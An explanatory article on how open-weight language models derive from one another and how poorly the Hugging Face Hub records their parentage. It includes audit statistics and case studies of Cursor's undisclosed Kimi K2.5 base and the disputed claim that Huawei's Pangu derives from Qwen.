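# Provenance and Documentation of Open-Weight Models

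## What it means for one model to derive from another

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most of these models are built from existing ones. A developer may train a released model further, blend it with another, or shrink it to fit on a laptop, then publish the result under a new name. Another developer may then modify that model in turn. Model provenance concerns which model came from which, and by what operation. A company needs this information to decide whether another firm's licence binds its product, and a security team that has found a flaw in one model needs it to identify others that may share the flaw.

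### Weights, checkpoints and hubs

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of numbers. The numbers in these tables are the model's parameters, or weights. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in tiny steps until the model predicts well.

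A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, and a single project can produce many. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the announcement of a small open model, describes a main training run followed by another 100 billion tokens of training so that the model can handle longer texts. The developers also promise to share intermediate checkpoints. Anyone who builds "on SmolLM3" therefore builds on one particular checkpoint, which the name alone may not identify.

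Developers differ in how much they publish. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) distinguishes closed models such as OpenAI's, partially open models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, and fully open models such as Olmo. Llama and Olmo are both open-weight models, but Olmo's developers also publish their data and code.

Most people download the files from a model hub, a website that hosts models. The largest is the Hugging Face Hub. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports more than 1.5 million models there, with over 100,000 added each month. A model on the hub can have a model card, a description page where the uploader can name the parent but often does not.

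### The operations

Full fine-tuning resumes training from a parent model's weights on a new dataset. The resulting weights have exactly the same shape as the parent's, but almost any of the values may have changed. The new dataset is usually small next to the one that made the parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites Llemma as an exception, since it was trained on 750 billion tokens on top of Llama 2, more than a third of what Llama 2 had received. Developers call training on that scale continued pretraining, but the operation is the same.

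Adapters are a cheaper way to the same end. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the parent's table W and learns a correction to it:

W' = W + BA

B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as W, but together they hold far fewer numbers. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows (a "rank" of eight), the correction needs 65,536. In practice a constant scales the product, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains. According to that article, the smallest possible LoRA adapter for all of Llama-3.1-8B, with a rank of one, has about three million parameters.

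The developer then ships only B and A. According to *PEFT checkpoint format*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's adapter software, saving an adapter produces a small weight file, a configuration file and a model card, and users must get the original model separately. In an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the weight file for an adapter to a model with 350 million parameters takes up 6.3 megabytes. The loading software reads the parent's name from the configuration file, which gives adapter developers a practical reason to identify the parent that developers of other kinds of descendant lack, although the format recommends the entry rather than requiring it. A developer can also add BA into W and publish W' as an ordinary full-sized model, in which case nobody can separate W from BA using that file alone.

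Quantization rounds each weight in a finished model to a coarser scale, with no further learning. The weights typically start at 16 bits each and often end at four, which shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size and makes the model slightly less accurate. Quantizing a model takes one command, which in an example from *gguf format* includes the names of the input and output files and a code for the precision.

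Merging is the operation with more than one parent. At its simplest it is a weighted average, position by position:

merged weight = λ × (weight in parent 1) + (1 − λ) × (weight in parent 2)

With λ at one half, a weight of 0.8 in one parent and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.6. Averaging two models trained separately from random starts generally doesn't produce a usable model. Shenaj (2026), in *Model Merging & Patching*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that averaging can work for models fine-tuned from one base because their weights have stayed in the same region, where points in between also perform well. The average of several such models can outperform each of them. The parents of a merge are therefore usually already related.

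Pruning removes parts of a model, such as whole layers or some of the units inside each layer, and the developer normally trains what is left to recover lost performance. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues matched the smaller model's layers to the layers they came from in the larger one. Pruning changes the model's shape, so the two models' files can't simply be compared position by position.

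Distillation is different because the new model need not receive any of the old one's weights. The new model, the "student", is trained to imitate the old one, the "teacher". In the formal version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token; in a looser version, it trains on text the teacher writes. The teacher's behaviour can carry over even without its weights. *Where Did This Sentence Come from?*, a study of models distilled to reason step by step, found that students produce steps traceable to the teacher on new problems.

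### What a weight file contains

None of these operations has to leave a record of the parent model in the new one. A file in the common safetensors format, which Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies, begins with eight bytes giving the length of a header. The header lists each table's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow it. A developer may add free text to the header, but the format has no field for the parent model.

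GGUF is a format popular for running models on personal computers. Its specification, *gguf.md* from the Linux distribution Debian, includes optional entries for the number of parent models and for each one's name, version and address. Readers of a file that omits these entries should treat the model's parentage as unknown. The entries are also easy to change. Debian documents a standard tool that copies a GGUF file with new metadata, or with chosen entries deleted, without changing the model itself.

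Two models can also have tables of the same shape without one deriving from the other. Open LLaMA has the same architecture as Llama 2 and the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), yet its developers trained it from scratch. Cisco, the networking company, uses the pair as its example of unrelated models that look related. Someone has to state the lineage separately or infer it from patterns in the numbers.

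### A family of six

Suppose a laboratory trains a model called Aspen from random weights. A hospital fine-tunes Aspen on medical text to make Briar. A programmer trains an adapter for writing code, merges it into Aspen's weights and releases the result as Cedar. A hobbyist averages the weights of Briar and Cedar to make Dogwood, and someone else quantizes Dogwood to four bits and calls the result Elm. A start-up then trains Fern from new random weights, on text generated by Briar.

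```
          fine-tuning
        ┌────────────► Briar ──┐
        │                      │  merging            quantization
Aspen ──┤                      ├─────────► Dogwood ─────────────► Elm
        │                      │
        └────────────► Cedar ──┘
          adapter, folded in

Briar · · · · text used as training data · · · ·► Fern
```

Aspen is the parent of Briar and Cedar, and Dogwood has two parents. Elm is a descendant of all four. Aspen and Fern are roots because both began with random weights. Each operation along the solid arrows is a derivation step, which turns a parent's weights into a new model. The six models and the solid arrows make up the lineage graph.

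Horwitz and colleagues define such a graph as a directed acyclic graph, meaning that the arrows have a direction and no route along them leads back to its starting point. It isn't a tree, because a merged model has more than one parent. The portion of the Hugging Face Hub that they mapped has about 63,000 models and more than 65,000 arrows. If every model had at most one parent, there would be fewer arrows than models.

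Suppose one weight is 0.50 in Aspen. Fine-tuning moves it to 0.54 in Briar, and the adapter moves it to 0.48 in Cedar. Dogwood gets the average, 0.51. If the four-bit scale has steps of 0.125, Elm gets 0.50, which matches Aspen's value only by coincidence. The weight at the same position in Fern might be −0.31. A single weight is therefore useless as evidence of descent, and any test has to look for agreement across a great many weights.

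### Does Fern derive from Briar?

Researchers who have written definitions disagree about this, and the disagreement is over what a definition is for.

Under Cisco's "Model Provenance Constitution", two models share provenance only if "a causal chain of weight derivation" connects them. Cisco wrote these rules to accompany a free tool for comparing models, which it released in April 2026 (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). Any of five conditions can establish the chain: training that starts from an existing checkpoint, distillation from a teacher, a mechanical change such as quantization or merging, an exact copy, or any sequence of these. The rules also list eight kinds of apparent relationship that do not count. For example, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B do not share provenance, because Meta trained the two sizes separately, and neither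 do two runs that merely used the same random seed.

Cisco argues for a narrow definition because, if similarity alone counted as derivation, licence claims could reach every model with a given architecture and security audits would fill up with false alarms. In doubtful cases it calls the models unrelated, reasoning that a wrong accusation does harm at once, while later checks may still catch a missed link.

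Whether Fern derives from Briar depends on how Fern was trained. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cisco and the firm VAIL, treats formal distillation as creating a provenance link, but currently not training on synthetic data alone. It classes the use of synthetic data as "model-mediated training influence", along with the use of labels, critiques and reward signals from other models. Under this definition, Fern derives from Briar if it was trained on Briar's output probabilities, but not if it was trained only on text Briar generated.

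Cisco's line between distillation and training on synthetic text is hard to defend on its own terms. Neither kind of training copies the teacher's weights, and they differ only in how much detail the student sees. Some real models are also hard to classify this way. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-7B started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on text generated by its own R1 model. Chang and colleagues uncontroversially class the Nvidia model as Qwen, based on its base weights. Whether R1 is also an ancestor depends on whether "Distill" in the name refers to distillation in the formal sense or to training on synthetic text. The procedure looks like training on synthetic text. Cisco lists synthetic-data pipelines among the "open frontiers" on which it expects to revise its rules.

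Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by asking a narrower question, whether two models' initial random weights were independent. If they were, the models count as independent, even if both were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other. Fern had its own random start, so it is independent of Briar however it was trained. Zhu and colleagues chose this definition because it permits a statistical test on the weights. Dependence has no direction under it, so Briar and Cedar count as dependent although neither came from the other. A seed fixes a computer's random draws, so two runs of the same design with the same seed can begin from identical weights. The resulting models would be dependent under this definition but unrelated under Cisco's rules.

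Adhikesaven and colleagues use a much broader definition. Their program ModSleuth reconstructs a model's history from public documents, and it treats anything upstream that affects the model's training or weights as a direct dependency. This includes models that wrote or filtered training text, software that extracted the text from scanned pages, and whatever went into making those. Fern depends directly on Briar, and through Briar on Aspen. Things that shaped developers' decisions without entering training, such as a model used for evaluation, count as indirect dependencies. Mere comparisons and citations don't count.

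| Case | Cisco | Zhu and colleagues | Adhikesaven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm and Aspen | Linked | Dependent | Direct dependency |
| Fern, trained on Briar's text | Not linked | Independent | Direct dependency |
| Fern, trained to match Briar's probabilities | Linked | Independent | Direct dependency |
| A new root whose training data Briar filtered | Not linked | Independent | Direct dependency |
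| Two separate runs from identical random weights | Not linked | Dependent | No dependency |

The definition in each column suits a different inquiry. Cisco's is for someone who wants to know whether one model might have inherited a flaw or a licence duty from another, and who will have to justify the accusation. Zhu and colleagues' definition is for an auditor who has two model files and no paperwork, and wants to know whether the weights have a common origin. The broad definition is for finding out what a model's makers relied on, including material whose terms of use they may have overlooked. Much of what they relied on leaves little or no trace in the weights.

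*Training Data Provenance Verification*, a paper on image generators, uses "provenance" even more broadly, to cover whether a model was trained on another model's synthetic images. Two plainer terms distinguish inherited weights from other kinds of influence. Weight lineage is the chain of derivation steps that produced a model's weights, which for Elm runs back through Dogwood, Briar and Cedar to Aspen. Training influence is the effect of another model through data, labels, scores or filtering, without any copying of weights. Fern has no weight lineage from Briar but a good deal of training influence from it, and that remains true if the start-up used formal distillation, which Cisco would call provenance.

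## How parentage is recorded on model hubs and how much is missing

A person who downloads Elm cannot identify Dogwood, Briar or Aspen from its weight file and has to rely on what the uploader wrote down. On the Hugging Face Hub, the main place for this is the base_model field of the model card, where the uploader enters the parent's ID. The ID combines an account name with a model name, as in google/gemma-2b. The model card is the README file in the model's repository, which is a folder of files with its own web page. The card begins with a block of machine-readable fields, including base_model, and continues in ordinary prose.

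The entry also becomes a tag that programs can search. A fine-tuned model's tag is `base_model:finetune:` followed by the parent's ID, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on the hub. If the laboratory behind Aspen used the account name north-lab, Briar's tag would be `base_model:finetune:north-lab/aspen`.

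The middle part of the tag is the relation type. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists four types: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantize. There is no type for pruning, distillation or converting a model to another file format, so uploaders who do these things must leave the relation out or choose a wrong one. For example, mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B is Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B in a different file format, but its relation type is fine-tuning, so a reader would wrongly conclude that someone had retrained the weights.

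Software fills in some model cards. Many merged models are made with a few popular programs, and Horwitz and colleagues note that these programs typically list the parents in the card. Training software also produces cards. Laufer and colleagues found the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the cards of about 30% of descendants, all of them fine-tuned models and adapters. Whether a model has a recorded parent therefore depends partly on which program its developer used.

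Where the field is empty, the parent may still appear in the card's prose or the repository's name. Anyone who knows the naming conventions can tell from the name of one popular download, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-q4f16_1-MLC, its family, version, size, kind of fine-tuning, precision and the software it runs on. Chen and colleagues found no link from Google's gemma-2b-it to the model Google had fine-tuned, though the name is just the parent's name followed by "it", a common abbreviation for "instruction-tuned". But uploaders can choose any name and don't have to follow these conventions.

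### What the platform checks

Most models on the hub have no base_model field, so in practice it is optional. The evidence on whether Hugging Face verifies the entries is indirect and comes from mistakes that stayed online. Besides the mislabelled Qwen3 copy, Horwitz and colleagues found models labelled as quantized that were not, and quantized models without the label. They also found that of 33,870 models that others had used as a source, 1,612 were no longer on the hub, which left entries pointing to nothing. One of the missing models, the original repository of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, still had 3,038 models pointing to it. Comparing each new upload with its declared parent would have caught many of the wrong labels, so Hugging Face evidently either doesn't make this comparison or doesn't act on it.

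Even a correct entry can be imprecise. The parent's ID gives an account and a name but no version, and owners can replace the files in a repository after release. Chen and colleagues examined 17 weeks of change logs from 2025 and found substantive updates to 145,445 models, or 8.0% of the hub. The card has a field for announcing a newer version, but only 1,899 repositories used it. If the hospital made Briar in April and the owner of Aspen's repository uploads corrected weights in May, the tag on Briar will lead readers to a checkpoint that Briar did not come from.

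### How many models name a parent

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count, based on the metadata of every model on the hub on August 8, 2025. Of 1,922,385 models, 568,496 (29.6%) had a base_model tag, and only 136,890 (7.1%) listed at least one training dataset. Only 148,729 (7.7%) had received at least one "like" from a user, so most models on the hub have had little attention.

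Chen and colleagues had downloaded the same kind of metadata six weeks earlier, on June 25, and got almost the same result. They found 540,838 descendants among 1,817,398 models, or 29.8%. (They also give 540,838 as the number of links between parents and descendants, but there should be more links than descendants because merged models have more than one parent. The figure is probably the number of descendants, because their separate counts of fine-tuned, merged and quantized models add up to it.) Horwitz and colleagues, using an earlier and smaller snapshot, put the share at under 30%.

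New uploads were no better documented than old ones. Between March and July 2025, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 27,311 new models a week, of which 7,432 (27%) named a parent, slightly below the share for the hub as a whole. If the hub has kept growing at that pace, it has added well over a million models since August 2025. The share naming a parent may have changed since then, but the 2025 figures show no sign that it was about to rise.

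### How many cards name the right parent

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) measured how many models have a card from which a reader could learn the immediate parent, a stricter test than whether the field is filled in. It examined a little over 800,000 models and narrowed them down in three steps.

| Models remaining | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
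| All models examined | about 800,000 | 100% |
| Has a model card | about 510,000 | 64% |
| Card has useful information about ancestry | about 330,000 | 41% |
| Card names the actual parent | fewer than 165,000 | under 21% |

The researchers first excluded the 290,000 models, at least 36% of the total, that had no card. They then used Meta's Llama 3 model to read the remaining cards. It found nothing useful about ancestry in about 35% of them, which ruled out roughly another 180,000 models. Together, the two groups make up about 470,000 models, or close to 60% of the total.

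For the last step, Horwitz and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen cards themselves. Many named only the root of the family. A card for Elm that read "a four-bit model based on Aspen" would be true and would pass the second step, but it would leave out Dogwood, Briar and Cedar. A reader could not tell from it that Elm contains weights trained on a hospital's medical text. Horwitz and colleagues estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 informative cards, or fewer than 165,000, named the true parent.

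The often-repeated figure of "one in five" is therefore an upper limit. If the real proportion in the last step were 40%, the result would be 132,000 models, or about one in six. The middle step also depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as useful information. The figure of 30% for the base_model field a year later is consistent with this, because the 2025 counts include every model with an entry, even if the entry is for a grandparent or a model that no longer exists.

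### Conflicting figures for missing cards

Some of the same researchers give larger numbers in a 2025 position paper that proposes the atlas of models. Horwitz and colleagues write in two places that over 60% of models on the hub have no documentation at all or lack any card, and in another that over 50% lack one. These can't both be good estimates of the same thing, and neither matches the 36% in the 2024 study.

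The position paper cites the 2024 study and two other papers for the 60%. In the 2024 study, 60% is the share of models with either no card or an uninformative one, and the position paper appears to have left the uninformative cards out of its description. It cites nothing for the 50%, which may reflect a stricter definition of a card, since some cards contain almost nothing.

In an independent check, Laufer and colleagues requested the card of every model on the hub individually and obtained 1,247,149, covering 67.04% of models. That leaves 33% without a card, close to the 36% of the year before. They counted even very short cards, the shortest having 11 characters. The reading that fits the most evidence is that about a third of models have no card, and well over half have either no card or a useless one.

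### When a blank field is correct

Together, these figures give a rough picture of the hub in mid-2025. A third of the models had no card, three in ten named a parent, and the rest, a little over a third, had a card but no parent in the field.

Being in the first or last group does not mean that a model's developer is hiding something. Aspen was trained from random weights, so its base_model field should be blank, as should every other root's. The hub hosts small classifiers and game-playing programs as well as language models, and a hobbyist can train some of these from scratch on a home computer. The metadata does not distinguish a root from a descendant whose developer skipped the field, because the field is blank in both cases.

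The only way to separate them is to investigate models one by one, which Chen and colleagues did for a sample. They drew 378 models at random from the 10% of text-generation models with the most downloads, a pool of 24,686. Two experienced developers looked up each model's history on developers' websites and in code repositories, and a third settled disagreements. The field was blank for 201 models, of which 79 were descendants and 122 were not.

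The remaining 177 models did name a parent, and only five of the entries were wrong, so 97.2% were right. Combining the two groups shows how much the field misses:

172 correct entries ÷ (172 correct entries + 79 missing ones) = 68.5%

Nearly a third of the descendants in this sample had no recorded parent. This is a far better result than the 2024 funnel suggests, but Chen and colleagues checked entries in a dedicated field for popular text models, while the 2024 study covered the cards of models of every kind and level of popularity.

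About 39% of the blank fields in the sample belonged to descendants, but the sample doesn't support applying that rate to the 1.35 million models without a base_model tag in August 2025. The sample covered popular text models, which often come from organisations with several related releases and some reputation to protect. The typical model with a blank field has hardly any users and may not be a language model. Applying the 39% rate would give more than half a million undocumented descendants, though the true number could be well above or below that.

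### Counting downloads instead of models

Most people who worry about provenance care about the models in use, and use is very uneven. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download logs. They excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million on the hub. The remaining 851,000 accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. An audit that gives each model equal weight therefore largely describes models with few downloads.

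Weighting by downloads makes the parentage record look more complete by one measure and less complete by another. In Chen and colleagues' data, models with at least one recorded parent or descendant make up 31% of the hub but receive 88% of downloads, so by that measure the public record covers most of what people use. However, 82% of all downloads go to models that others have built on, many of which are roots. Models that name a parent receive only about 15% of downloads, half their share of the hub. A download-weighted count of base_model fields would therefore look worse than the plain count, but this is harmless because the most popular models tend to have no parent to name.

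Automated downloads can distort download figures. Longpre and colleagues point out that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, fetches an old Meta model called OPT-125M every time its developers' automated tests run. To reduce such effects, they also did a count that included only models less than a year old. In that count, organisations that mainly repackage other people's models, for instance by quantizing them, received over 22% of recent downloads. Missing parent records matter a good deal for these repackaged models, since all of them descend from other models.

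The hub's metadata often lacked derivation and other details, even for popular models. Longpre and colleagues therefore paid trained annotators to establish these by hand for the 2,875 models at the top of the weekly download rankings, which account for about half of all downloads. Four of the paper's authors work at Hugging Face.

### The families that are on record

Chen and colleagues used the links that developers recorded to group models by root, and found 25,184 families of very uneven size. Four fifths have five members or fewer, while 117 have more than 1,000. The ten largest contain 173,593 models, about 31% of all those with any recorded relative. The largest in June 2025 was the family of Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model, with 32,554 members, of which 32,497 were direct children of the root. The family of FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, was nearly as large and also consisted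 almost entirely of direct children.

Fine-tuning, including adapters, produced 79.0% of the recorded descendants, quantization 18.6% and merging 2.4%. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41% of quantized models have no descendants, since developers prefer to build on the full-precision original. A family from IBM's Granite series, which Laufer and colleagues use as an example, shows the usual pattern. The root has 13 quantized copies and five fine-tuned models as children. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children, but through them the family reaches five generations and 147 models.

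How deep model families appear depends on what one counts. Chen and colleagues traced every route from a root to a model with no descendants and found 1,008,871 routes with an average length of six. Merging inflates these figures because a merged model continues every route that leads to any of its parents. In the example family, two routes end at Elm, one through Briar and one through Cedar. Merging Elm with another model that also had two routes leading to it would produce a model with four. A few heavily merged models, one of which lists 65 parents, can therefore generate an enormous number of long routes. This is how merging can be the most common operation in 48.5% of the routes while producing 2.4% of the descendants.

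Lineages look shallower when each model is counted once. Among about 314,000 models that Horwitz and colleagues examined, 55% of the language models were one step from the root and just over 5% were five or more steps away. More than 96% of the models that work with images were one step away. An auditor tracing a language model would usually have to establish one or two links, but occasionally a great many.

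The longest recorded line of descent on the hub has 40 steps, from Command R, a model by the Canadian company Cohere, to a model named command-r-1-layer. Every step is recorded as fine-tuning, but the final model's name suggests that someone was gradually removing layers, which is pruning. If so, the record lists the ancestors correctly but mislabels the operation at every step.

Where both a parent and its child have cards, Laufer and colleagues found that the parent's is about twice as long on average, and that the child's is shorter by roughly 5,000 characters. The median card on the hub is only about 238 words. A short card can be enough if the developer has only quantized a model, since it can refer readers to the parent's card for the rest. But that works only if the link to the parent is present and correct, so the base_model field matters most on cards with the least other information.

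All these measurements of families are biased because they rely only on recorded links. If the hobbyist who made Dogwood had left the field blank, Dogwood would look like a root with Elm as its only descendant, and a researcher would count two small families instead of one larger one. Missing links make families look more numerous, smaller and shallower than they are. When Horwitz and colleagues inspected the 800 largest groups of connected models by hand and filled in parents that uploaders had omitted, some of these groups joined together.

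Links also disappear after developers have recorded them. Chen and colleagues found that users deleted an average of 6,190 models a week in the spring and early summer of 2025. Only 127 of these had descendants, but deleting them left 528 other models a week that nobody could trace back through the hub.

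## Why developers leave the parent out

A blank parent field does not show whether the uploader forgot to fill it in, did not know the parent or wanted to hide it. The cause matters because a reminder at upload would help developers who forgot, but not those who wanted to hide the parent. Some evidence comes from researchers who filled in blank fields on the Hugging Face Hub and found that the parents were hard to identify. More comes from a few prominent launches between June 2025 and September 2026, in which outsiders pointed to a parent, or to borrowed parts, that the developer had not mentioned.

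### Ordinary omissions

Uploaders can leave the base_model field blank without breaking the hub's rules. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for checking lineage, describes the field as still optional and unverified in July 2026, when the hub had about 2.9 million repositories. Many licences require credit to the original developer, but they typically require only that a licence text and a copyright notice stay with the files, not that the uploader fill in the metadata.

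Uploaders who aren't required to name a model's parent have little reason to do so. Typing one ID takes seconds, but it helps strangers who may later want to trace the model, not the uploader, who already knows where it came from. Adapter developers have more reason to name the parent, because the software that loads the adapter looks for the parent's name. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Hugging Face also ran a sprint asking the community to propose missing metadata by hand. Such a sprint makes sense only if outsiders can often identify the parent.

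In the sample that Chen and colleagues checked, public sources gave the ancestry of all 79 descendants whose parent field was blank, so nobody was keeping these parents secret. Neglect is the best explanation for most of the blanks that anyone has filled, though this reasoning is partly circular, because the checkers would have missed a well-hidden parent.

Automated uploads probably add to the omissions. A script that quantizes and publishes hundreds of models will record the parent for all of them or for none, depending on a line or two of code. The audits of the hub counted software-written cards but not the parent fields that software left blank, so the size of this effect is unknown.

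Some uploaders can't name a model's full ancestry because an earlier uploader left out a parent. If Dogwood's card lists no parent, the person who quantizes Dogwood to make Elm can truthfully name Dogwood but nothing earlier.

A business may also use a model without handling its files. Yuskeselieva's article on AI licensing, *Beyond the source code* (2026), describes inference providers, which are companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to the outputs. Aggregators such as OpenRouter put many providers behind a single address. A customer at the end of this chain may not know which model produced the outputs, and has to look for its licence. Such ignorance is plausible for someone who buys outputs, but much less so for a team that continues training a model, because the team had to choose the weights it started from.

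### Secrecy and licence terms: Composer 2

On March 19, 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing code, to more than a million daily users. Cursor advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" but did not mention that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, Yuskeselieva reports, an independent developer found the connection in responses from Cursor's servers. *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives the model ID as kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. The "k2p5" evidently stands for K2.5, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

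A Cursor co-founder acknowledged that not disclosing the base model had been a mistake. Moonshot did not object. It publicly congratulated Cursor on the release and called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership", because Cursor had obtained access through the inference provider Fireworks AI. Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 names Kimi K2.5 as the base, according to 吴's (2026) report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which was also built on Kimi K2.5.

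Trade secrecy may explain the silence at launch, since a rival who knows the parent can download the same weights and start from them. But the secret can't have been worth much, because Cursor stayed with Kimi K2.5 after the parent became known, and Harvey, an American company in a similar position that makes AI for lawyers, disclosed that it built its model Tenet on Moonshot's later Kimi K3. 吴 describes technical details that Harvey published, including about 1,750 simulated legal work environments and roughly two months of specialised training. Those environments are Harvey's advantage over competitors, and it can keep their contents private while naming the parent.

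The licence gave Cursor a reason to name Kimi. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence. Under the standard version, people who pass on copies must include the copyright notice and the licence text. Moonshot's version also requires attribution in large-scale commercial use. This addition matters for a product like Composer 2 because its users receive generated code over the internet and never get a copy of the weights, so a notice required only with copies might never reach them.

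Yuskeselieva leaves open whether Cursor met the condition, but thinks the public record suggests that the two companies settled the matter between themselves. A separate commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so Cursor may have had no duty to give attribution. If it did, the launch announcement did little to fulfil it.

In principle, licence conditions can also discourage disclosure, because a developer who names a parent alerts the parent's owner that its terms apply. This explains little about Composer 2, since the condition at issue was a requirement to give credit, and Cursor would have avoided only the acknowledgement by ignoring it. If the omission was deliberate, Cursor more likely disliked the acknowledgement than the legal burden. It may have wanted to look like a developer of frontier models, or been uncomfortable about a Chinese parent, but the co-founder's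 admission, as Yuskeselieva reports it, includes no motive.

### The prestige of training from scratch: Pangu Pro MoE

Training a large model from random weights takes far more computing power and skill than fine-tuning one, so a company that has done it has shown more technical ability. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* gives a further reason in the case of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which wanted to show that models trained on its own Ascend chips could compete with the world's best at a time when American export controls were cutting China off from Nvidia's chips.

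Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model has 72 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only some of them for each token. Its developers reported training it on 13 trillion tokens.

On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub. In it, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei had built a model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model by Alibaba. They alleged "upcycling", in which a developer copies the weights of a smaller, ordinary model into a larger mixture-of-experts model and trains the result further.

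Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights spread around their average in the tables of each layer's attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. For each of four kinds of table, they plotted this spread as a curve across the layers and correlated the curves of different models, where 1 would be a perfect match in shape. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four kinds, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

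TMTPost, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the post's second piece of evidence was that Huawei's published code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is weak evidence about the weights, because developers often adapt open-source code for running models, and permissive licences require them to keep such notices. The line indicates that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which it could have done even if it trained the weights itself.

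Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, the research division responsible for the model, replied the next day. It denied that the model was "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and called it the first large-scale model built entirely on Ascend chips, according to a Reuters story carried by The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reports that Huawei acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had properly labelled and licensed all such components, which answers the point about the copyright line but not the one about the correlation.

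There are good reasons not to treat Pangu's correlation of 0.927 as proof of descent. The method takes "high correlation" as a sign of descent but sets no threshold. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family. If the Qwen models at the upper end were trained separately, a similar training recipe alone can produce a score of about 0.9. If some of them were made from others, the high scores support the method. The public record does not always show which is true. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, note that Alibaba's technical report leaves it unclear whether Qwen2.5-7B was trained from Qwen2-7B or from scratch. Missing records of parentage therefore make it harder to calibrate the tests meant to compensate for them.

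The test also uses few data points, since each curve has one value per layer and a model of this size has only a few dozen layers. Billions of weights are reduced to a few short series. Smooth curves with similar trends can correlate strongly by chance or because the models have similar designs.

Other results support HonestAGI's method. Yoon and colleagues found similar curves for a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba openly upcycled from one of its own smaller models, the same operation they accused Huawei of. They also found a close match between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B in the feed-forward tables, a separate part of each layer. Zhang and Goldstein later ran the method on a benchmark of models with known relationships, and it was right 99.6% of the time, although the benchmark lacks some kinds of derivation, including enlarging a smaller model.

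The dispute ended without an agreed finding. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, and the person behind the post remained anonymous, claiming to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that people argued for days over a bare figure of 0.927 and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Anyone could download both models, but once the analysis was gone, a checker would have had to reconstruct it. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in their own comparison of 25 models and listed it under "models of unclear origin". Huawei's motive explains why the accusation hurt but isn't evidence of whether it was true, so the case is at most a possible example of concealment.

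A dispute in India shows that such accusations can rest on weak evidence. Sarvam AI received computing subsidies worth about $11 million from the government's IndiaAI Mission and said that it had trained its model from scratch. According to 虎嗅网, outsiders opened the model's configuration and found an attention design and a reinforcement-learning method associated with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Sarvam's chief executive then said that the team admired DeepSeek and had learned from it. DeepSeek has published both techniques, and a team can apply them to a model that began with random weights. The account therefore doesn't contradict Sarvam's claim, although the commentary treats it as an exposure.

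### National models with foreign parents

When a government pays for a national model, the origin of the weights becomes a political question. A foreign parent may suggest that the country still depends on someone else's technology, or that public money bought less than announced. Some governments also attach legal consequences to a model's country of origin. Three cases from 2026 fit this explanation to different degrees.

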